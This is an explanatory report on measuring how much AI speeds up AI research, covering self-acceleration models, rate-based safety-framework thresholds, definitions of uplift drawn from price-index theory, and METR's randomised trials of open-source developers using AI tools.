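# Measured AI research speedups as a signal that AI progress is accelerating itself

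## What a research speedup multiplier measures

A research speedup multiplier is how many times faster research goes with artificial intelligence (AI) than without it. A multiplier of 1 means AI has no effect, 2 means the work goes twice as fast, and anything below 1 means AI slows the work down. The multiplier matters most for research on AI itself, because companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use their AI systems to help build the next ones. If that help speeds up progress, better systems arrive sooner and can then help more. One way to find out whether this has begun is to wait for the long-run trend of AI progress to accelerate, and another is to measure how much AI speeds up researchers today.

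### How AI takes part in AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI helps with all of these, though unevenly. Designing an experiment mostly means writing and debugging code and preparing data, and at some companies AI now writes most of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026. Running a large experiment means spreading the computation over many machines and watching for failures. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about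 two hours, while the company would normally expect it to take two to three days of work. For analysis, researchers use AI to draw plots and look for patterns across many runs.

People still make most of the choices about what to investigate. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement by comparing its next step with the researcher's at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic chose moments when the human choice was known to be poor, and another copy of Claude judged the comparisons, so the results are better evidence of improvement between models than of how models compare with people.

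Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how such help could feed back on itself. Better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, since a company can run many copies of them at once, and the larger workforce then produces still better systems. This feedback loop, called self-acceleration, could run fastest in software, because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately, whereas improved chips usually take years to manufacture and install.

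Several frictions work against the feedback loop. Discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and a training run can take three months or more however capable the researchers are. For the case where AI does all the research, Chan, Winter and colleagues use a number, r, to compare how fast the workforce grows with how fast the problems get harder. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at a steady pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r is above 1. Historical data for three subfields of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is wide and the estimates assume that no other bottleneck appears. Chan, Winter and colleagues judge that current productivity gains are still too small for the loop to set off explosive acceleration,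 but that newer systems are probably approaching that point.

Fast progress is weak evidence of self-acceleration. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that progress can be rapid without any self-amplification, and that research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible.

### Triggers set on capability and on speed

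Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set thresholds for stricter precautions. Some thresholds are level-based, meaning they depend on what an AI system can do. An older Anthropic threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". Others are rate-based, meaning they depend on how fast AI is progressing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three rate-based thresholds. OpenAI's is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress.

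A trigger set at full automation can come too late, because AI can greatly speed up research while people still do part of it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made this objection in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A trigger based on the rate of progress covers that case, but it requires measuring that rate.

Anterola and colleagues propose to do so from benchmark scores. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single score, and calculate a company's rate of progress from two of its leading models:

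rate = (later score − earlier score) ÷ time between the two releases

Acceleration is a company's recent rate of progress divided by its historical rate. The proposed threshold for alarm is five times the historical rate over at least three months. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the result depends on which earlier model is used as the starting point. Progress ran at 2.66 times the historical rate when measured from Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, and at 3.29 times when measured from Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days earlier. Both figures are below five, but they differ by almost a quarter, and a two-point error in Mythos's score alone would change the lower one to 2.3 or 3.0.

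Because of this noise, it takes many data points to establish that a trend has bent. Suppose a company's progress really doubles, from 16 to 32 index points a year. It releases a model every three months, and scores typically miss the trend line by two points. Two models then give an estimated multiplier of 2, plus or minus about 1.4, which is compatible with no acceleration. Three models over six months narrow the margin to 0.7, and five models over a year narrow it to 0.3, assuming the historical rate is certain.

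METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used about a year of scores from the faster period. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (Over many repetitions of a study, 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.) The interval accounts only for scatter in the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 once METR included models from other companies.

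A trend in model scores also lags behind any current research speedup, because the work that raised a new model's score was done before that model could assist anyone. Nor does a trend identify the cause of a change. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI systems can reliably complete on their own now doubles about every four months, instead of every seven. That is 1.75 times the earlier pace, but more computing power or more staff could produce the same acceleration.

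A with-and-without comparison can measure a speedup without data on a trend over time. An experimenter gives people today's AI tools for some tasks, withholds them for others, and compares the working times as soon as the tasks are finished. The result measures the speed of those people's work, which is different from the speed of AI progress, but AI is the only intended difference between the two conditions. Such comparisons are becoming harder to run. In a February 2026 update on its trial of software developers, METR (2026) found that a growing share of them did not want to do half of their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour.

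### The comparison with a world without AI

For a given piece of work, the speedup multiplier is a ratio:

speedup multiplier = time the work would take without AI ÷ time it takes with AI

Nobody can observe how long the same task takes the same person both with and without AI. A developer who has fixed a fault with AI cannot fix it again without AI as though for the first time, so every study has to estimate the time it cannot observe. Randomised trials assign AI to tasks or people at random, so that the two groups differ only by chance in everything else. Surveys ask researchers to estimate the missing time themselves, and studies of output use the years before AI tools as the comparison.

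The phrase "without AI" also needs a definition. The most elaborate attempt at one is in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, which is a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* defines an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which compares the rate of algorithmic progress with and without AI systems from after 2024. Algorithmic progress here means getting more capability out of the same computing power. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much of this progress in one week as it would in five weeks without those systems.

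Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a multiplier of 5 for an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers, 25 for one that outperforms the best AI researchers, 250 for one vastly better than those researchers, and 2,000 for one that far exceeds people at every cognitive task. They say the forecast rests largely on intuitive judgement. Their model uses the multiplier to convert human working time into calendar time. They estimate that people alone would need about four years to get from the superhuman programmer to the superhuman researcher, unless the programmer turned out to be a superhuman researcher already. With a multiplier that climbs from 5 to 25 along the way, the step takes about 0.3 years.

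The ratio depends heavily on how the world without AI is defined. Researchers in that world may still run experiments on AI systems and use them in a fixed role such as generating training data, but may not use them to write code or choose experiments. Staff and computing power are assumed to follow their historical growth trends, whatever the company really has. Without this rule, a company that dismissed researchers whom AI had made redundant would raise its multiplier sharply without any change in its AI, because the imagined company without AI would become slower. The definition also fails if AI makes a discovery that unaided people never could, because the ratio is then infinite.

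### Faster researchers and faster progress

"Speedup" can refer to two quantities, and a threshold for one means something quite different when applied to the other. Researcher uplift is the multiplier on people's work, so an uplift of 2 is equivalent to each researcher doing everything twice as fast. Overall speedup is the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress as a whole. It is smaller because progress also depends on computing power, which does not increase just because researchers work faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise notes that labour is only a fraction of what goes into research, so research output rises by less than the uplift on human tasks. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates that a researcher uplift of 2.83 corresponds to an overall speedup of only about 1.77.

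The multiplier in *AI 2027* lies between these two quantities. It accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, which is why Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a roughly hundredfold speedup of coding to yield a multiplier of only 5. But it leaves out progress from adding computing power. To include both algorithmic progress and added computing power, forecasters use effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. For example, in a forecasting study, METR (2025) defined a threefold acceleration of progress in terms of the growth of effective compute.

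An example from Anthropic's safety policy, reproduced by Anterola and colleagues, illustrates the difference. In the example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Making two years of progress in one would require 81-fold growth. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would ordinarily take three years. Algorithmic progress must therefore be three times as fast for the overall speedup to reach 2.

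Researcher uplift, as defined above, is serial: each person works faster. Parallel uplift is equivalent to adding people who work at the old speed. Doubling researchers' speed helps more than doubling their number, because additional researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. However many engineers join the team, they have to identify an improvement, build it and test it, probably several times, before the factory makes robots any faster. If a project consists of twelve such steps in sequence, each taking a week, engineers who work twice as fast finish in six weeks, while adding a second team of the same size may save no time. AI agents provide both kinds of uplift, since they work quickly and a company can run thousands of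 them, so a count of agents overstates their serial uplift.

### Converting percentages into multipliers

Studies often report a change in working time, which can be converted to a speedup multiplier by dividing the old time by the new time. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, so they worked at 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84 times, their usual speed. If they had taken 20% less time, the multiplier would have been 1 ÷ 0.80, or 1.25.

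| Reported result | Calculation | Speedup multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 19% more time | 1 ÷ 1.19 | 0.84 |
| 20% less time | 1 ÷ 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 50% less time | 1 ÷ 0.50 | 2 |
| 80% less time | 1 ÷ 0.20 | 5 |
| 50% more output in the same time | 1.50 ÷ 1 | 1.5 |

The multiplier rises faster as the time saved grows. Cutting time by 50% gives a multiplier of 2, and cutting it by 80% gives 5, so a small error in measuring a large time saving becomes a large error in the multiplier. "20% faster" is ambiguous, since some writers mean 20% less time (a multiplier of 1.25) and others mean 20% more output per hour (1.2). Each end of a confidence interval converts separately, so an interval from 10% less time to 30% more time becomes a multiplier range of 1.11 to 0.77. Because that range includes 1, the study does not establish whether AI helped or hindered.

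Analysts first have to measure how much AI speeds up particular people on particular tasks and correct the result for the method's biases. They then have to convert the corrected researcher uplift into an overall speedup and infer from that whether AI progress is accelerating itself. Only after these steps can a company or a government decide whether the evidence justifies an alarm or a pause in AI development.

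## Which tasks the speedup is measured on

The size of a speedup multiplier depends on whether the analyst times the work people did before they had AI or the work they do with it. The two differ because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. An engineer who can write code twice as fast will probably write more of it, and may take on projects that used to be too slow to be worth doing.

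In a May 2026 note, METR distinguishes three measures of speedup, or "uplift". Old tasks are those a person would do on a typical day if AI did not exist. New tasks are those the same person chooses once AI is available, whether or not they involve AI.

uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with AI

uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI ÷ time they take with AI

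uplift in value = value of a day's work with AI ÷ value of a day's work without AI

Value can mean revenue, papers or anything else the person is trying to produce. Uplift in value matters most for AI progress, which depends on what researchers accomplish. It is also the closest of these measures to researcher uplift, because a researcher who did everything twice as fast would normally produce twice as much value in a day.

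### A day of documents and pull requests

In METR's example, a software engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), with or without AI. AI doubles how fast the engineer writes pull requests but doesn't speed up the documents.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time per document | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Time per pull request | 1 hour | ½ hour |
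| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests per day | 4 | 8 |

The old tasks, four documents and four pull requests, took eight hours without AI and take six with it, so uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33, or +33%. The new tasks, four documents and eight pull requests, would take twelve hours without AI and take eight with it, so uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, or +50%.

To calculate uplift in value, METR needs a rule for what a day's work is worth, and supposes that

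value = √(number of documents × number of pull requests)

The day is worth √16 = 4 without AI and √32 = 5.66 with AI, an increase of 41%. Under this formula, the engineer does best by dividing the day equally between pull requests and documents. Spending six hours on pull requests and two on documents would yield twelve pull requests and two documents, worth only √24 = 4.9.

The measures spread further apart when AI helps more. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one and the engineer still divides the day equally, output goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request to four of each. The old tasks now take 4.8 hours instead of eight (+67%). The new tasks would take 24 hours without AI (+200%). Value rises from √3.2 = 1.79 to √16 = 4 (+124%). An alarm set at a twofold speedup (+100%) would go off if it used new tasks or value, but not if it used old tasks.

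### Why uplift in value lies in between

In both cases the measures come out in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The economist A. A. Konüs published this result in 1924 as part of the theory of price indices. When some prices fall, people buy more of the goods that have become cheaper. To measure how much better off they are, a statistician can compare what either their old or their new shopping basket costs at the old and new prices. Using the old basket understates the benefit because it ignores what people gain by changing their purchases, while using the new basket overstates it because people would not have bought those amounts at the old prices. In METR's version, the time a task takes corresponds to its price, and the working day corresponds to the budget.

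The engineer's first example shows why the limits hold. With AI, the engineer could repeat the old mix of tasks and get through 1.33 times as much of it in a day, so any other mix the engineer prefers must be worth at least as much. The upper limit holds because, without AI, the engineer could match the value of a day with AI in at most twelve hours, by repeating the new tasks. Producing 5.66 documents and 5.66 pull requests would be worth just as much and take only 11.3 hours. Dividing 11.3 by the 8 hours in a day gives 1.41 again.

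*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the inequality for people who choose their tasks to maximise value and for whom doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

### Cobb-Douglas and CES production functions

A formula for how inputs combine into output is called a production function. METR's value formula is a simple case of the Cobb-Douglas function, which for the engineer has the general form

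value = documents^(1 − s) × pull requests^s

where s is the share of time the engineer spends on pull requests, here one half. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, people keep dividing their time in the same proportions however fast one of the tasks becomes. If AI makes pull requests g times as fast, value rises by a factor of g^s. This gives √2 = 1.41 in the first example and √5 = 2.24 in the second.

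Other work may respond differently. Kwa compares the possibilities to shoes and spreads. A left shoe is of little use without a right one, while butter and margarine can largely replace each other. If coding and the rest of research are like a pair of shoes, extra code soon becomes useless, and researchers who code faster will move their time elsewhere. If they are like butter and margarine, researchers will spend more time on coding. A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") covers the whole range with one number, the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero for shoes, 1 for Cobb-Douglas and large for spreads. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the resulting uplift as

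uplift in value = [(1 − s) + s × g^(σ − 1)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

where s is the time share before AI. The formula breaks down at exactly σ = 1, but approaches g^s as σ gets close to 1. Applied to the engineer whose pull requests become five times as fast, and who spent half the day on them before AI, it gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Time on pull requests with AI | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
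|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.67 | 1.91 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 83% | 1.67 | 3.00 | 4.33 |

When the elasticity is zero, the engineer keeps the old mix of tasks, so all three measures agree. The more easily the engineer can replace documents with pull requests, the further the measures diverge.

The estimated gain also depends on whether the analyst measures the time share before or after AI arrives. Cunningham works out the gain from a fivefold speedup on tasks that take up 10% of a person's time. If 10% was the share before AI, output rises by 8.7% at an elasticity of zero and by 40% at an elasticity of 2. If 10% is the share after AI arrived, output rises by 40% at zero and by 8.7% at 2. An analyst who knows both shares can work out the elasticity from the change. In the table, for instance, a rise from 50% to 83% implies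 an elasticity of 2.

Cunningham doubts that a single elasticity can describe very large changes, and gives the example of a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. People would start making all sorts of things out of gold, but nobody could predict this from how people respond to small price changes today.

### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Cunningham compares AI to a technology that cuts the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota and leaves other car prices unchanged. A buyer who switches to the Cadillac gets a somewhat better car, but is not richer by the old difference in price.

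In an example from METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, an academic uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If this takes four hours of a 40-hour week and AI doesn't speed up the other 36, uplift on new tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. Uplift on old tasks is 1, since the academic would not have built a website before. By the inequality, uplift in value is between 1 and 3.9, and it is probably near the bottom of that range if the website contributes little to the academic's research. Such tasks may be one reason why the survey's median answer was 3 for speed but only 1.4 to 2 for value.

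People's earlier choices help show how much a Cadillac task is worth. *Formal Uplift* describes how one of its two authors began building personal apps only when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Earlier AI tools had made apps easier to build, but not enough to persuade him. Cunningham and Whitfill conclude that the apps were never worth much to him, even though each would once have taken months. They suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

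The value of these tasks also has a lower limit. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's whole statistical method for one check. He estimates that most of his colleagues get a speedup of less than 25x on such work. If they choose sensibly and still pick this work over writing important code by hand, an hour of it with AI must be worth at least an hour of that coding. The same work would have taken less than 25 hours without AI, so each of those hours was worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of an hour of important coding.

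### Hulten's theorem and an estimate for the whole economy

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, estimated how much AI could raise US productivity. They sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI reduced the time by about 80%, a fivefold speedup.

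Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, a database that lists the tasks that make up each occupation. They weighted each task by its share of the occupation's working time and by the occupation's share of all US wages. Tasks that did not appear in the conversations counted as having no speedup. To add up the gains, they used Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small productivity improvement in one part of an economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's economic weight. For a single group of tasks, this amounts to

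ln(uplift in value) ≈ share of old working time × ln(speedup)

where ln is the natural logarithm. METR condenses the estimate into one line. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and those tasks become five times as fast, so the gain is 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177, which METR gives as about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory spread the gain over the ten years they allow for the whole economy to adopt AI, and report it as 1.8% a year.

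A fivefold speedup is large enough that the calculation works only if people keep spending the same share of their time on the accelerated tasks, as under a Cobb-Douglas function. If they did exactly the same tasks as before, the gain would be 10% (1 ÷ (0.89 + 0.11 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.10). In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the estimate using a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function for the tasks within each occupation. The gain fell to 0.7–0.9 percentage points a year at an elasticity of 0.5 and rose to 2.2–2.6 points at 1.5. Separately adjusting for tasks at which Claude often fails lowered the original estimate of 1.8 points to 1.0–1.2.

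METR thinks the 17% is too high, although weights taken from old tasks might be expected to make it too low. Each O*NET task groups many different tasks, and AI does not speed up all of them equally. Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week writing documents, including two hours on short memos that AI makes five times as fast to write. AI would cut the old ten hours to 8.4, a speedup of 1.19. But the worker now asks Claude for many more short memos, and these are the only documents that appear in the conversations. An analyst who applies the fivefold speedup to all ten hours greatly overstates the gain. Anthropic's CES version has the same weakness because it also assumes one speedup for everything within an O*NET task.

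Tamkin and McCrory mention that people probably bring Claude the tasks it helps with most, and that the conversations do not show how long users spend checking and correcting the results. Both would make the true gain smaller than the measured one.

### When the inequality fails

People choose their tasks according to how much they think AI helps, and they can be wrong. The developers in METR's 2025 trial, for example, believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Suppose AI doubles how fast the engineer writes documents and doesn't speed up pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and spends six of the eight hours on pull requests. The day then yields four documents and six pull requests. These would take ten hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 1.25, which is less than the 1.33 on old tasks. Uplift in value is lower still, at √24 ÷ √16 = 1.22.

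People may also have aims other than getting the most done today. Kwa suspects that some researchers write more code than is useful because coding with AI is fun, and METR notes that people may spend time on a tool now to be faster with it later.

Diminishing returns can change the order even when everyone chooses well. If a day's work in METR's first example were worth only the square root of the earlier amounts, its value would rise from 2 to 2.38, a factor of 1.19, which is below the uplift on old tasks. But the engineer would still need 11.3 hours without AI to match a day with it, so uplift in value remains 1.41 if the analyst defines it by the time needed to produce equal value.

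How participants pick their tasks determines which measure a trial comes closest to. METR thinks AI had little effect on the choice of tasks in its early-2025 trial, so the change in speed was probably close to the change in value. In its next trial, some developers told METR they had begun to attempt different types of tasks, ones that suited AI agents, so the time differences may not reflect differences in value.

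An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task, as in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 relative to the older model. Nobody could switch to other work, so Cadillac tasks cannot inflate this figure, but it also leaves out whatever researchers gain by changing how they spend their time.

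## Randomised trials of AI assistance

Trials of AI assistance can randomise people, so that each participant works either with or without AI throughout, or tasks, so that each participant does some tasks with AI and some without. Randomising tasks compares people with themselves, which removes most of the noise from differences in skill, so a trial with few participants can detect smaller effects. METR randomised tasks in its early-2025 trial of experienced programmers.

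### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code is public). On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were about ten years old, contained 1.1 million lines of code on average, and had strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

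Each developer first listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up any that would take longer than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tools or none. Otherwise, they could not use generative AI, including language-model autocomplete, but could still use a search engine. Developers did the tasks in any order they liked and usually recorded their screens. They submitted the finished code to the project, where another developer typically reviewed it, and they made any changes the reviewer asked for. Finally, they reported how long they had worked on the task before and after the review.

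When they could use AI, most developers chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat window and an AI agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. They mainly used it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were among the best available at the time. Although 93% of the developers had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor, so METR gave them a short training session.

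The trial measured the percentage change in working time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers defined the tasks before random assignment, so using AI to write longer code or split one job into several could not by itself improve the result. Their pay gave them no reason to hurry, but it was the same in both conditions.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, partly because random assignment had happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI condition, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which in this case compares tasks of similar forecast difficulty. After this correction, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. This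 interval corresponds to speed multipliers from 0.98 down to 0.72.

One end of the interval is close to no effect, so the trial is weak evidence about the exact size of the slowdown, but it is much stronger evidence that AI did not give these developers a large speedup on these tasks. The trial also measured the effect of allowing AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it, because developers did not use AI in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings Becker and colleagues labelled.

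### What the developers believed

Before random assignment, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their working time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning and asked them to predict the result, offering each up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. The experts' predictions were even further off than the developers'.

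| | Change in working time with AI | Speedup multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' prediction | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 |

After weeks of working under both conditions, the developers still overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 ÷ 0.84).

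The developers could generally tell a long task from a short one. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. But they were wrong about whether AI would make a task take more or less time. Experience did little to correct this mistake, perhaps because they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

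One participant maintained a browser engine of about a million lines of JavaScript, and did 19 tasks for the trial on weekends over five weeks. He forecast that writing a large batch of tests with AI would take one hour, but it took 4 hours and 20 minutes. The AI agent repeatedly failed to follow the conventions in neighbouring files, so he had to check its work and rewrite his instructions. Sometimes it then produced three or four good tests in a row before going wrong again. He found this more fun than writing dozens of similar tests by hand, but he didn't think it was faster.

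### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations, using screen recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between subsets of the tasks. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other nine. The trial was too small for reliable comparisons between subsets, so they call this part of the analysis speculative.

The researchers labelled what developers were doing in the recordings at intervals of about ten seconds, and had usable labels for 74 tasks, or 84 hours of video. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code, reading and searching for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

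Much of the AI's output was not good enough to use. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and solved it by hand.

The size and age of the projects probably made this worse. Several developers reported that AI made unwanted changes elsewhere in the code. It also lacked information that experienced contributors had never written down. For example, one developer knew that a particular line had to stay to keep the program compatible with older data, but the model had no access to that information.

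The developers' expertise limited how much AI could help. Before each task, they rated how familiar they were with that kind of work, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. AI was more useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone changes the code) estimated that AI had saved him three hours.

Developers were free to work without AI, so the other causes would not have slowed them down if they had used it only where it helped. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism as a separate cause of the slowdown. A developer who wrongly believes that AI saves time will keep using it on tasks where it makes them slower.

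Several checks suggest that flaws in the experiment did not cause the slowdown. Becker and colleagues reviewed 54 recordings and found only three cases of developers using AI when it was forbidden, and such cheating would tend to make the two conditions look more alike. Developers who had not accidentally left out any tasks showed a similar slowdown, which suggests that it did not come from developers dropping difficult tasks more often in one condition. An unfamiliar editor is also an unlikely cause, because developers who used similar editors in both conditions took 24% longer with AI. Other ways of measuring time and other statistical methods gave similar results.

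Becker and colleagues could not rule out that the slowdown arose partly because developers did more than the task required when they had AI. Developers wrote 47% more code, relative to how long the task was forecast to take, when they could use AI. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 16% of the time if AI had no effect, and longer code is not always better. Developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were also slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the slowdown. Some developers said that they had overused AI because they were in an experiment, but the data show no clear difference between them and the rest. Others said that AI made the work less tiring, so they may have accepted being slower. Lack of practice with the tools could also have contributed, but developers showed no clear improvement over their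 first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

### Why earlier trials found gains

Earlier trials had mostly found that AI made programmers faster. In a 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as the user types, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took 56% less time. In a 2024 trial at Google by Paradis and colleagues, engineers with AI took 21% less time on a set task. Cui and colleagues combined field experiments at three companies and found that developers with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more pull requests.

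| Trial | Work | Result with AI | Speedup multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One small program, written from scratch | 56% less time | 2.27 |
| Paradis and colleagues | A set task at Google | 21% less time | 1.27 |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work at three companies | 26% more pull requests | 1.26, if pull requests stayed equally valuable |
| Becker and colleagues | Developers' own tasks in mature projects | 19% more time | 0.84 |

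The earlier trials probably found larger gains because they differed in their tasks, participants and measures of productivity. Better AI cannot explain the larger gains, because participants in the earlier trials generally had weaker models. None of the earlier studies that Becker and colleagues reviewed is known to have tested a model better than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

Peng and colleagues' task was close to ideal for AI. A simple web server is a common programming exercise, so the model's training data probably included many similar programs. Participants started from nothing, so the AI did not have to fit its code into a million existing lines. Participants could see the tests their program had to pass, whereas the code in METR's trial also had to satisfy a reviewer who cared about style, documentation and future maintenance.

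The participants also differed in experience. Several earlier studies had found that AI helps less experienced workers most. METR's developers had years of experience with the code they were changing, and the larger slowdown on familiar tasks is consistent with this pattern.

Field experiments such as Cui and colleagues' cover ordinary work by experienced developers, but they count output without specifying beforehand what developers should produce. A developer with AI may split the same work into more pull requests. Counting lines of code has a similar problem. Gambacorta and colleagues found in a 2024 field experiment that AI raised output by 55%, measured in lines of code, but AI often writes more lines than a person would to do the same thing.

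All of these trials could therefore be right about their own participants and tasks, so applying any one of them elsewhere is risky. METR's confidence interval does not cover that risk, because it describes how much the result might vary if the same kind of developers did more of the same kind of tasks. The reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates how much the results of new trials might vary if the effect of AI differs between settings as much as effects typically do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, a new trial has a 95% probability of finding that tasks take between 55% less time and 193% more, which corresponds to multipliers from 2.2 down to 0.34. The estimated average is still a slowdown of 10% to 20%, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%.

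That range is based on an analogy with other fields, and trials of similar software developers may well vary less. But if the range is even roughly right, a later trial could find a substantial speedup without any improvement in AI. To show that newer AI helps more, an experimenter would have to test it on the same people doing similar work.

### The follow-up trial

METR began such a trial in August 2025. Ten of the original 16 developers took part, and METR recruited 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, they described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. By then many of them used coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. METR lowered the pay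 from $150 to $50 an hour.

METR (2026) reports a large change among the returning developers, and little effect among the new ones:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Speedup multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

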